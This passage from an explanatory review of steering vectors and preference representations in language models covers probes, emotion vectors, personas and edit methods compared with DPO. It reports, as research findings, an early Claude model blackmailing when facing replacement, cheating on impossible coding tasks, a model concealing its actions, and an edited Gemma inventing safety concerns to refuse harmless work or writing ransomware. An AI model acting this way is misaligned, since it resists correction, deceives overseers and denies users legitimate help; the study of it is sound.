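The contrast with the text encoder is partly a matter of degree, because the encoder's difference also moved towards the evil persona's preferences, by 2.2 points compared with Gemma's 5.7. On another question, an instruction to lie did change the sign of the encoder's score, reversing its ranking of true and false statements. Under the evil persona, the difference clearly changed sign only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, it shrank towards zero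 but did not cross it.

### Changing the choice

For the third test, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in one prompt. They added the preference vector to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other, which should favour the first task. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, task A with hidden state (1, 0) scores 0.6, and task B with hidden state (1, 1) scores 1.4. Adding 0.5w to A's state and subtracting 0.5w from B's puts A ahead, with a score of 1.1 to B's 0.9.

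Gemma chose the edited task in about 1% of answers at an edit strength of −0.06 and about 99% at +0.06. Strength is a fraction of the average length of the hidden states at the edited layer, so the edits were small compared with the states. A positive edit for one task was a negative edit for its rival, so both percentages mean that the choice followed the edit about 99% of the time. The edits worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random vector of the same length had no effect.

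The exact endpoints of the swing from 1% to 99% deserve some caution because they come from an exploratory analysis. The researchers chose the layer using 50 pairs of tasks and strengths up to 0.05, then measured the effect on 150 other pairs. After looking at those results, they extended the range of strengths shown to 0.06. Two pairs also appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task from the first set. None of this could create such a large swing.

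Editing only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one could reliably make the model choose the other, but raising one did little. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already favours most ordinary tasks strongly, which leaves little room to raise them.

Qwen failed this test, although its probe reached a correlation of 0.946 at its most accurate layer, higher than the 0.874 at Gemma's edited layer. The edit changed the chance of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Raising the strength to as much as 2.0, twice the average length of a hidden state, did not help. The pilot used only ten pairs and six layers. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a selection of its components, and edits at a single layer may work less well in such models. Whatever the cause, the probe's accuracy in Qwen did not show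 that the model's choice depended on what the probe measured.

### Emotion vectors and choices between activities

Anthropic's researchers reported a similar result in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). They listed 171 words for emotions, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who experience each one, and recorded its hidden states as it read the stories back. They then used these states to compute a vector for each emotion. Unlike Gilg and colleagues, they did not use choices to find their vectors.

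The researchers then described 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings", and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. The activation of the emotion vectors strongly predicted how much the model preferred an activity, and vectors for pleasant emotions went with stronger preferences. Adding a vector while the model read an option also shifted its preference for that option, and vectors for pleasant emotions increased it. Anthropic states that the results do not show whether the model feels anything.

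In a blog post, Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, reports the size of the original effects in Elo points, a rating scale that comes from chess. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the edited activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo formula, the chance of beating an unedited rival with a rating D points lower is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

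An activity initially chosen over its rival half the time would therefore be chosen about 77% of the time after the first edit and 15% after the second. Across emotions, the correlation between how well a vector predicted preferences and how much it changed them was 0.85.

Hong repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 205,200 stories and the same numbers of emotions and activities. The predictive result replicated. For 139 of the 171 emotions, the vector's activity as the model read an option correlated with the option's rating at above 0.3 or below −0.3. The "hostile" vector had almost the same correlation as in Claude (−0.71 in Llama, −0.74 in Claude).

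Adding an emotion moved ratings in the expected direction for only three of the 35 emotions. The effects were also tiny: "content" lowered the ratings of the edited activities by 4.6 points, and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Hong points out that the effects still tracked the predictive correlations, but inversely (r = −0.96), and suggests that the model's safety training reversed the average effect. On this account, adding a pleasant emotion made Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly, which outweighed the higher ratings for helpful ones.

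That explanation is doubtful. In an earlier, smaller run, Hong found the expected sign for all ten emotions he checked, so the reversal may depend on details of the procedure. He attributes the small effects to Llama's narrower range of ratings. But the range is only 3.6 times narrower, while the effect of "content" is about 46 times smaller than that of "blissful" in Claude. The edit may also have been too strong. Its strength was half the average length of the hidden states, about eight times the largest value Gilg and colleagues show for Gemma.

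*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion steering moved all nine tested models in the expected direction. But it reported the activity of the target emotion inside the model, which an edit could raise without changing any choice, so the result does not settle whether models represent how much they favour an option.

### What the emotion vectors measure

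A vector that changes choices may not represent what its label suggests. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may capture only part of how a model represents its situation, such as whether it has run out of options or whether someone is monitoring it. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from emotional stories would contain some of this information even if the model has no separate representation of emotions. Editing along the vector would then work only where the emotion and the situation occur together.

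Some of Anthropic's own findings fit this account. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs of a test in which it learned that another system would replace it. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The "desperate" vector also increased cheating on impossible programming tasks, though in some cases the model's written reasoning remained composed. Peiris takes the composure as a sign that the vector stands in for something other than desperation. Anthropic interprets it as an internal state that affects behaviour without showing in the text, and the result alone is consistent with both interpretations.

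The more telling evidence on preferences comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Peiris reports that the activity of emotion vectors on preferred tasks correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, and at −0.14 to 0.22 with valence, how pleasant the emotion is. The card concludes that the vectors reflect heightened engagement more than positive emotion. In Sonnet 4.5, preference had gone with valence instead, so the relationship between emotion vectors and choices may vary between models.

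Peiris proposes testing the two accounts by measuring the activity of the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed its actions. Anthropic had reported other internal measurements for those episodes, but no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors stay flat while features for concealment are active, the vectors fail to measure something important. The dispute is about what the vectors represent, and either account is compatible with the finding that adding them changes Sonnet 4.5's choices.

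### One axis for what is good and what is true

Gilg and colleagues trained the preference vector on choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones, with average scores 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. This may be because models use much the same direction to represent what is good and what is true, an idea Lu, Song and Wang (2025) propose in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*.

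Researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then applied principal component analysis to the model's hidden states. At one layer, the first component, which is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, accounted for 26% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's final choice. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

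Next they computed a separate axis from simple claims about alphabetical order, such as "a comes before b". Measurements of the same hidden states along this axis and the earlier one had a correlation of 0.995. For an axis computed from pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlation was 0.96. They call the shared direction the Valence-Assent Axis.

Adding the vector made the model more likely to rate news headlines as positive, even though the vector came only from opinions about values. It also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had almost no effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". A vector that favoured one position or one answer letter should have shifted choices within the neutral pairs too.

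The axis also affected the model's reasoning. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote, in support, that "i" comes before "h". Such arguments, with false premises that fit the conclusion, became more common in all eight models tested as the edit away from the truth got stronger. On debatable claims, the same edit could make the model write arguments for or against. At the strongest settings, the judge classed 67% of the arguments against and 37% of the arguments in favour as sound.

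It is less certain that the axis represents favour. The researchers computed it at the last token before the answer, by which point the answer is largely determined, and "support", "positive" and "right" are all ways of agreeing. The axis might therefore represent the intention to endorse something, which is closer to agreeing with it than to liking it. The method also guaranteed an effect on the value statements, because for each layer the researchers kept only the range of strengths over which the model's average response to those statements rose steadily. The effects on headlines, words and facts are better evidence, because the researchers did not select for them.

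### The strength of a preference and its direction

Most of the edits so far are meant to raise a model's preference for one option and lower it for another. In a study of word order, an edit instead changed how strongly the model preferred whichever option it already favoured. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied phrases such as "men and women", where both orders are grammatical but one is more common. They used 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages and counted how often each order occurs in large collections of web text.

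The researchers tested six models, which usually favoured the more common order but often got the strength of the preference wrong. They then trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B to predict |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of the more common order in the web text. This quantity is 0.4 when writers use one order 90% of the time, whichever order that is, so it measures how strong the convention is but not which order is more common. The best version of the probe ranked phrases by strength with a correlation of 0.58. A sparser version reached 0.52 using an average of only 12 of the 2,560 numbers in each hidden state.

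When they added this probe's vector, unlikely orders became more likely and likely ones less so. Where an ordinary preference edit adds a constant to the log-odds, this one acts more as if it multiplied it by a factor k:

log-odds → k × log-odds.

With k = 0.5, a preference of 90% falls to 75% and one of 10% rises to 25%. Adding a constant would have moved both in the same direction. The real effects were less regular. The edit weakened the preference for "men and women" in languages where the model preferred that order, and weakened the preference for "women and men" in Turkish, where the model preferred that order instead. Almost nothing changed in Japanese and Chinese, because the model gave the usual order a probability close to 1.

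Yang and colleagues conclude that the direction represents the strength of a preference. If so, adding the vector and subtracting it should have opposite effects, one sharpening preferences and the other flattening them. But they describe flattening when they add a large multiple of the vector, and their "men and women" example shows flattening when they subtract it. An edit that only disrupted the model's computation might also push probabilities towards the middle. Testing random vectors of the same length would help to tell these explanations apart.

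### One vector, several personas

A model's preferences, if it has any, could belong to the model or to the character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues measured new preference scores for each of six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character called Damien Kross, and one called Aura. Damien Kross's scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's.

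They then applied the default assistant's probe to the hidden states that Gemma produced under each persona. The probe's predictions had a weak positive correlation (0.24) with the evil persona's scores. The correlation should have been slightly negative if the probe could only detect what the default assistant would like. When they trained a probe on one of the seven characters and tested it on another, all 42 combinations did better than the similarity of the two characters' preferences would suggest.

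The transfer is far from complete, and a probe remains strongly biased towards the persona it was trained on. For pairs of personas that did not include the default assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the scores of the persona being tested and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. Training on four personas instead of one, while keeping the total number of tasks at 2,000, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

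The edit transferred to other personas better than the readings did. Applying the default assistant's vector to both tasks moved the six personas' choices from about 5% to 95% on average. In free text, the edit's effect depended on the persona. When the model answered questions about itself, an edit of strength 0.03 raised a judge's rating of the evil persona's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. The default assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every strength, so the vector does not itself encode evil.

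To address the objection that the vector measures obedience to the persona prompt, Gilg and colleagues used pairs of one harmful and one harmless task. If the vector increased obedience, adding it anywhere should have pushed the evil persona towards the harmful task. Instead, the persona chose whichever task received the positive edit, even when that task was harmless. The edit still moved choices from 10% to 90% when the persona prompt was in an earlier message rather than next to the tasks.

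Retrained personas give mixed results. A probe trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct again beat the baseline for all 11 characters fine-tuned from that model. But when the researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the default assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Retraining can apparently change preferences in ways that the original model's probe does not detect.

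### Does an edit reveal a preference or impose one?

As with neuron 8172, changing a model's choice by editing a direction does not show that the model uses that direction when unedited. The model may already compare options along that direction, or the edit may override a decision the model makes in some other way.

Gemma probably does not need the preference vector to compare tasks. Gilg and colleagues deleted the part of every hidden state that lies along the vector and had Gemma choose again. It made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, and many more choices should have changed if it needed the vector. This is a more direct test of whether Gemma uses the vector than the probe's accuracy, its response to changed preferences and the failure of random vectors, which all suggest that it does.

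The researchers suggest that the comparison is spread over many directions, so the model can still make it when any one of them is removed. They also mention that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the hidden state to matter, but their own control counts against this, since deleting a random direction changed between 4% and 25% of the choices. A further experiment supports the idea of several directions. After removing the preference vector from the recorded hidden states, the researchers trained a new probe on what was left. It predicted scores on familiar topics almost as well as the original probe, but its accuracy fell sharply on unseen topics. The preference vector seems to be the most general of several signals, and the model's choices do not depend on it alone.

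A further complication is that part of what Gemma stores about a choice is evidently just the position of the task to pick, with no evaluation of its content. Gilg and colleagues showed it the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the hidden states at the end of the user's message from one prompt into the other. This reversed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. In a smaller set where copying worked 84% of the time, they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, and the copied states still redirected the choice 31% of the time.

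The edit is better described as imposing a new ranking, through a direction that normally carries information about rankings, than as revealing what the model secretly favours. In one test, unedited Gemma complied with none of the harmful requests. With the edit at a strength of 0.05, it complied with 65% of them, and some of its replies contained working ransomware. No other measurement suggests that the default assistant favoured such requests before the edit. This description explains why the edit can produce choices that the model would never make by itself, and why the same edit has such different effects on different personas.

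Gilg and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on salience. The edit might make a task stand out, and the model might then work on whatever stands out. Salience does not easily explain some of the effects, though. Under a negative edit, Gemma invented safety concerns to refuse harmless requests and rated its own willingness at 0 out of 10. Under a positive edit, it rated its willingness at 12 out of 10 but turned down some work as beneath it. The vector seems to affect the model's attitude to a task as well as its attention, though a positive edit does not always make the model more cooperative.

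### From choices to other behaviour

A revealed preference also matters more if it extends beyond the question used to measure it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made each of 20 unedited models carry out the tasks it chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

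Stated preferences predict effort less well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how much five leading models favoured various entities, then tested whether those preferences affected behaviour in other settings. All five gave donation advice in line with their preferences and more often refused to recommend donations to entities they ranked lower. On a reading test, two models were slightly more accurate when the question involved a preferred entity, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. The researchers found no effect on complex tasks that required many actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) likewise reports a gap between how models rank outcomes and how they perform when a preferred outcome depends on success.

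In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences inferred from standard questions did not consistently account for how language models played games against others. Estimating preferences together with departures from ideal play predicted new decisions better.

Asking a model about itself may add little information about how it will behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they do. On its measure of predictive accuracy, a model's answers about itself scored 0.24, its answers about capable AI agents in general scored 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. The self-reports apparently reflect a general idea of how AI systems behave, which is a reason to fit vectors to a model's actual choices rather than to what it says it likes.

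None of these behavioural studies edited hidden states, so they can't show how far an edited preference would spread. They do show that unedited models don't always work harder for the options they choose. An edit that makes Gemma pick a task 99% of the time may therefore not change how well it does that task.

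## How are edits computed, and can they match preference fine-tuning?

Some steering vectors come from averaging a model's hidden states on contrasting texts. Others come from training on human preference data, the same kind of data DPO uses. In models of up to about 8 billion parameters, both kinds of edit have matched or beaten DPO on some tasks, but few of the comparisons gave the edits and DPO equal data or tuning.

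### Difference of means

The simplest method needs texts that show a trait (positives) and texts that show its opposite (negatives). A researcher runs the model on both, records the hidden states at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

v = average of the positive hidden states − average of the negative hidden states.

Suppose the positive hidden states are (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so v = (2, 0). The second entry varies within each group, but its average is 2 in both, so it cancels out. When each positive text has a negative partner, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same result. The differences in this example are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and Activation Addition would use only one of them.

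The method requires no training, and researchers usually add v at the layer where they measured it. Its weakness is that v includes every average difference between the groups, even those unrelated to the trait. If the positive texts are also longer, for example, adding v may lengthen the model's answers.

### Principal components and probes

Principal component analysis, which Lu and colleagues used to identify their axis of agreement, finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels. For the four hidden states above, the first component is about (0.85, 0.53), and it accounts for 72% of the variation. Adding it would raise the second entry as well as the first, even though the second entry doesn't distinguish positives from negatives. Running the same analysis on the differences within pairs gives (1, 0), because subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes the variation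 they share. The method works best when the trait is the main thing that varies. It also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so a researcher still needs some labels to know whether to add or subtract it.

A probe does use the labels. A logistic probe predicts whether a text is positive from

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and training adjusts w and b to fit the examples. The weights w can then serve as a steering vector. Inference-Time Intervention, the 2023 method that made Alpaca more truthful, uses probes to decide where to edit. It fits one probe to the output of each attention head and edits the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out texts. The edited heads can lie in several different layers.

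As Gilg and colleagues found with Qwen, a place where a probe is accurate may not be a useful place to edit. Zhang and colleagues trained small edits at eight attention heads, choosing the heads by probe accuracy, by the effect of zeroing each head, or at random. The table gives the percentage of replies that contain the passage's answer for ConFiQA, and the win rate against human-written summaries for TL;DR.

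| Basis for choosing heads | ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B | ConFiQA, Qwen2.5-14B | TL;DR, GPT-J-6B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 85.6 | 75.2 | 46.8 | 50.2 |
| Effect of zeroing the head | 78.6 | 83.5 | 54.6 | 56.1 |
| Random (best of three) | 66.1 | 74.9 | 50.7 | 48.6 |

The heads chosen with probes performed best in one of four cases. In the other three, they did little or no better than the best randomly chosen set. The ConFiQA columns are a less controlled comparison, because Zhang and colleagues trained the heads chosen by the zeroing test in two groups of four and each of the other sets as a single group of eight. For TL;DR, they trained every set the same way.

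### Training an edit on human preference data

RAHF was an early attempt to build edits from human preference data, though its end product is a change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on preference pairs so that it would react differently to an instruction to be a good assistant and an instruction to be a bad one. In a variant, they trained separate good and bad models. They then ran the same response under both instructions and subtracted the hidden states token by token:

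v = h(good instruction) − h(bad instruction).

Using the same response both times kept the two sequences aligned. Finally, they trained a LoRA update to reproduce the edit by minimising the squared distance between the updated model's hidden state and h + αv, with α = 5. They did this at every second layer from 10 to 20 in a 32-layer model. The new weights have the same effect as the edit, so the finished model runs without it.

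With GPT-4 as the judge, the single-model version of RAHF beat an older OpenAI model in 87.4% of comparisons, compared with 83.7% for DPO. Human raters preferred the single-model version to DPO in 41% of comparisons, preferred DPO in 21%, and called the rest ties. But on MT-Bench, a set of 80 harder two-turn questions, the single-model version scored 5.51 out of 10, DPO scored 5.68, and the two-model version scored 5.74. Overall, RAHF was about level with DPO. RAHF also beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin, but the reinforcement learning baseline was probably badly tuned. It won only 44.7% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, far below the 73.5% for plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

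Most of RAHF's benefit seems to depend on the preference training before extraction. When Liu and colleagues took the difference from a model without this training, the MT-Bench score fell to 4.41. RAHF therefore takes more compute than difference of means, since a developer has to fine-tune one or two models before computing any vector.

In 2024, researchers turned to training the edit itself. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) argued that vectors computed from differences in hidden states may not match the intended behaviour, and introduced Bi-directional Preference Optimization, or BiPO, which trains a steering vector with a loss modelled on DPO's. For each labelled pair, DPO's loss depends on a gain:

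g = (rise in the preferred response's log-probability) − (rise in the rejected response's log-probability),

where both rises are relative to the original model. The loss is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−βg)),

and β sets how quickly it falls as the gain grows. At the start of training, g is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.3, the gain is 0.8 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.37.

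DPO reduces this loss by changing the model's weights, while BiPO freezes the weights and trains only the vector v in h′ = h + v, at one chosen layer. For Llama-3-8B, v contains 4,096 numbers. BiPO also trains with v subtracted and the two responses swapped, so that multiplying v by a negative number favours the opposite behaviour.

LoReFT, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced the same year, makes the edit depend on the hidden state:

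h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The matrix R picks out a few directions in the hidden state h. Rh is the state's current position along those directions, and Wh + b is the position the edit moves it to. Training adjusts R, W and b. Suppose R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0) and b = 3. The edit then sets the first entry to 3, whatever it was before, and leaves the second unchanged, so (1, 2) and (5, 2) both become (3, 2). A plain steering vector would move both states by the same amount. LoReFT normally learns from examples of desired responses rather than preference pairs. In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues applied it at four layers together.

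### Following the gradient of a value function

RE-Control (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes a new edit for every token the model writes. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) describes and extends the method. RE-Control starts with a reward model that scores complete responses. A small network called a value function, V, then learns to predict that score from the hidden state at each token. Training pulls V's prediction at the last token towards the reward, and each earlier prediction towards the one that follows.

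When the model writes, RE-Control starts with an edit u of zero and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest:

u ← u + η∇V(h + u),

where ∇V is the gradient of the value function and η is the step size. As an example, take h = (1, 2), V(h) = −(h₁ − 3)² and η = 0.1. The gradient for the first entry is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, so the first step raises that entry from 1 to 1.4. The gradient there is 3.2, and the next step reaches 1.72. The steps shrink as the entry approaches 3, where the predicted reward is highest. Ashrafi and colleagues take 100 steps per token. Their value function has about 34 million adjustable numbers, so the method is light compared with retraining a whole model but heavy compared with adding a fixed vector.

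Pref-CTRL and the Pref-CTRL paper's implementation of RE-Control both edit the hidden state after the last layer, rather than at an intermediate layer. These edits therefore use only the direct route of the two described earlier.

RE-Control learns from the score of each response separately. Pref-CTRL also uses the labels that record which of two responses people preferred. It adds a margin loss,

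−log(1 / (1 + e^−(V(preferred) − V(rejected)))),

which has the same shape as DPO's, and a further term that keeps the value of the model's own response close to that of the preferred one. The second term is there to stop the value function from exaggerating the difference between responses, which can lead the edit to chase high predicted values at the expense of good text.

Ashrafi and colleagues tested both methods on Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-8B with 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets: SHP, which draws on Reddit answers, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Three language models judged the outputs against responses that people had preferred. Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and judge, but by 1.3 percentage points or less in nine of them. The reported significance tests are questionable because even a gain of 0.2 points,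 or two answers in 1,000, is listed as statistically significant.

DPO beat Pref-CTRL in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, it led by 2.2 to 6.6 points. On the same task, Pref-CTRL had a better average score from the reward model (−5.29 against DPO's −5.59), but the independent judges still preferred DPO's answers. Pref-CTRL's value function had learned to predict that reward model's scores, so the higher score mostly shows that the edit achieved what it was optimising.

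### Vectors from preference pairs without training

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025; IJCAI 2026) introduced PaLRS, a more recent method that returns to difference of means and uses only 100 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. PaLRS runs the model on each response without its question and reads the hidden states at the formatting tokens just before the model would start to reply. The difference between the average hidden states for preferred and rejected responses gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position.

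To choose among them, La Cava and Tagarelli take the candidate that extends furthest in the direction of μ, the average hidden state for preferred responses. They then rescale it to the length of μ and add it at every token position:

h′ = h + α(|μ| / |v|)v.

In the worked example, μ is (3, 2), whose length is about 3.6. Rescaling v = (2, 0) to that length gives (3.6, 0), and a strength of 0.2 adds about 0.72 to the first entry of every hidden state. The strengths finally chosen ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. These edits are large compared with those of Gilg and colleagues, who needed a strength of only 0.06, on a similar scale, to control Gemma's choices between tasks.

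PaLRS searched layers from 30% to 90% of the way through each model and chose late intermediate layers, all between 72% and 88%. The selection rule may favour later layers because it compares raw lengths, and differences between hidden states tend to grow with depth, as Liu and colleagues note.

La Cava and Tagarelli tested the method on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using separate vectors for maths and programming. On a shortened version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 8B's score rose from 0.72 to 0.82. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.15 to 0.23. All five models improved on both tasks, though OLMo's gain in maths, from 0.75 to 0.77, was no larger than the estimated error of the shortened test.

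PaLRS also matched or beat DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, on both tasks in every model. Computing the maths vector for Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, against 2,444 for DPO. Two features of the experiment make this comparison less favourable to PaLRS than it looks:

- DPO had little chance to learn. Its largest run used 10,000 pairs in batches of 256, which amounts to about 39 weight updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 20 of them.
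- The PaLRS scores are for the best random sample of 100 pairs and the best strength from a grid search. Picking the best of many runs inflates a score if the search uses the same questions as the final test, and the search takes time beyond the 25 seconds.

The gains over the unedited models are better evidence than the ranking against DPO, although the grid search may have inflated those gains too. The task is also unusual for preference tuning, because in maths and programming the preferred response is usually the correct one. The results don't establish that 100 pairs are enough for preferences about tone, helpfulness or safety.

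### Small trained edits at attention heads

Zhang and colleagues trained edits at the outputs of a few attention heads, just before the model adds those outputs to the residual stream. If z is a head's output, their constant-vector edit is

z′ = z + αv,

and their low-rank edit is

z′ = z + αBAz / √k,

where A and B are thin matrices and k is their rank. After the head's output matrix, the constant edit becomes an ordinary steering vector in the residual stream, limited to the directions that this head can write to. The low-rank edit depends on z, much as a LoRA update does.

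They chose where to place the edits with their zeroing test, which finds components that support or oppose the preferred answer. They edited four supporting and four opposing heads for ConFiQA, and only four supporting heads for positive film reviews on IMDb. For TL;DR summaries, they trained low-rank edits at 16 heads separately, reviewed the resulting summaries of 40 posts, and kept eight heads. The edited heads can come from up to eight layers, so the method isn't tied to a single layer.

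The training loss has the same form as DPO's, with a different gain. Let s(y) be the model's score for a response y, and let d = s(preferred) − s(rejected). Then

g = d(with the edit) − d(without the edit).

For example, if the preferred response leads by 0.5 without the edit and by 1.3 with it, the gain is 0.8. On IMDb and TL;DR, s is the average log-probability per token. On ConFiQA, it is the average gap between the logit of each response token and the highest logit among the other tokens. Training adjusts v, or A and B, to lower the loss, with a small penalty on large values, while the model's weights stay fixed.

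These edits are very small, with 256 trained numbers for IMDb, 1,024 for ConFiQA, and 8,192 or 16,384 for TL;DR, depending on the model.

### Results against DPO

On ConFiQA, Zhang and colleagues measured whether a reply contained the passage's answer anywhere and whether it was only that answer. On TL;DR, a language model compared each summary with one written by a person, seeing the two in both orders. The table gives percentages. "Head edits" are the constant-vector edits for ConFiQA and the low-rank edits for TL;DR.

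| Method | Llama-3-8B, contains answer | Llama-3-8B, exact answer | Qwen2-7B, contains answer | Qwen2-7B, exact answer | GPT-J, summary wins | LION-Llama-3-8B, summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4 | 3.7 | 39.3 | 0.2 | 44.4 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 3.9 | 62.1 | 84.7 |
| BiPO | 82.0 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 51.9 | 78.0 |
| LoReFT | 83.0 | 52.1 | 89.9 | 77.3 | 47.1 | 67.5 |
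| Head edits, all tokens | 81.9 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 16.3 | 61.7 | 79.1 |
| Head edits, prompt only | 82.5 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 25.0 | 52.8 | 82.8 |

No method was best in every case. On ConFiQA with Llama-3-8B, responses included the passage's answer most often with DPO, but gave it in exact form much more often with BiPO than with DPO. With Qwen2-7B, LoReFT scored highest on both measures. The head edits improved on the original model in nearly every comparison, but editing all tokens in Llama-3-8B produced no exact answers.

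For summaries, the head edits came closest to DPO. Editing all tokens in GPT-J gave a win rate 0.4 points below DPO's, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.9 to +3.1. In LION, editing only the prompt gave a win rate 1.9 points below DPO's (−4.7 to +1.1), while editing all tokens was clearly worse than DPO. Both of these intervals allow for a real disadvantage of several points. The better choice of tokens also differed between the two models, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse than the better result for each model.

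On IMDb, the head edits made reviews as positive as DPO did while changing the model's predictions less. The change, measured by KL divergence, was about 0.0166 per token for the head edits and 0.0183 for DPO. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. BiPO and LoReFT did not reach DPO's level of positivity at any strength tested.

The methods used different training data and computing resources. Other developers had already trained the DPO models on their own data, while Zhang and colleagues trained the head edits on 240 preference pairs for ConFiQA, 1,024 for IMDb and 8,192 for TL;DR. For TL;DR, they trained 16 heads and reviewed the results by hand, but tried only one or two configurations of LoReFT, which may explain why it did worse than the original LION model. On ConFiQA, they also chose the strength of the head edits using a score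 that favoured short, exact answers, and the DPO models had no such adjustment. The table is good evidence that a few thousand trained numbers can greatly change a preference in these models, but it can't show whether editing or DPO makes better use of the same data.

An edit trained before DPO can also improve the model further afterwards. Zhang and colleagues took the head edits they had trained on the original models, applied them at all tokens to the DPO versions, and readjusted only the strength. GPT-J's win rate rose from 62.1% to 68.6%, and the share of Qwen2-7B's replies containing the passage's answer rose from 79.3% to 89.3%. The edits made no clear difference to LION's summaries or to how often Llama-3-8B included the passage's answer.

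### Editing the prompt or every token

A researcher also has to choose which tokens to edit. An edit to the prompt alone affects later tokens only indirectly, through the stored keys and values. Editing every token also changes the hidden states directly each time the model predicts a token.

With edits at all tokens, about 82% of Llama-3-8B's 2,048 replies contained the passage's answer, but none consisted of the answer alone, so the exact-match score was 0%. For example, when the expected answer was "Jane Conrad", the model wrote "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist", which fails the exact match only because of the extra words. A score of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the replies were wrong. The other measure can be too lenient, since it counts a reply that mentions the answer only to deny it.

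To give an exact answer, the model has to begin with the name and then stop. An edit to the prompt's representations can make the reply more likely to begin with the name while having little effect on whether the model then stops. An edit at every token can also affect stopping, because it still acts after the name is complete. Suppose the log-odds of stopping over continuing are 1.0 at that point, a probability of 73%. If the vector that helped produce the name also lowers these log-odds by 2, the probability of stopping falls to 27%.

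This explanation fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They trained a separate vector for each schedule, so the schedules differ in their vectors as well as in which tokens are edited. Poor tuning is a less likely cause, since the score they used to choose the editing strength favoured short, exact answers in both cases. Qwen2-7B showed a milder version of the same trade-off. Editing all tokens made it include the passage's answer more often (83.0% against 66.8%) but give it in exact form less often (16.3% against 25.0%).

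Longer texts create the opposite problem, because the prompt's influence can fade as the reply grows. When Liu and colleagues built the two-model version of RAHF, they noticed that the good and bad instructions had less effect later in the response, so they trained only on its first 64 tokens. Fading would also explain why GPT-J wrote better summaries with edits at all tokens. Zhang and colleagues added edits to the DPO model on IMDb, where the prompts were two to eight tokens long and the reviews typically ran to more than 200. Editing the prompt alone changed the sentiment only slightly. Editing every token made the reviews much more positive, but it also moved the model's predictions further from the original.

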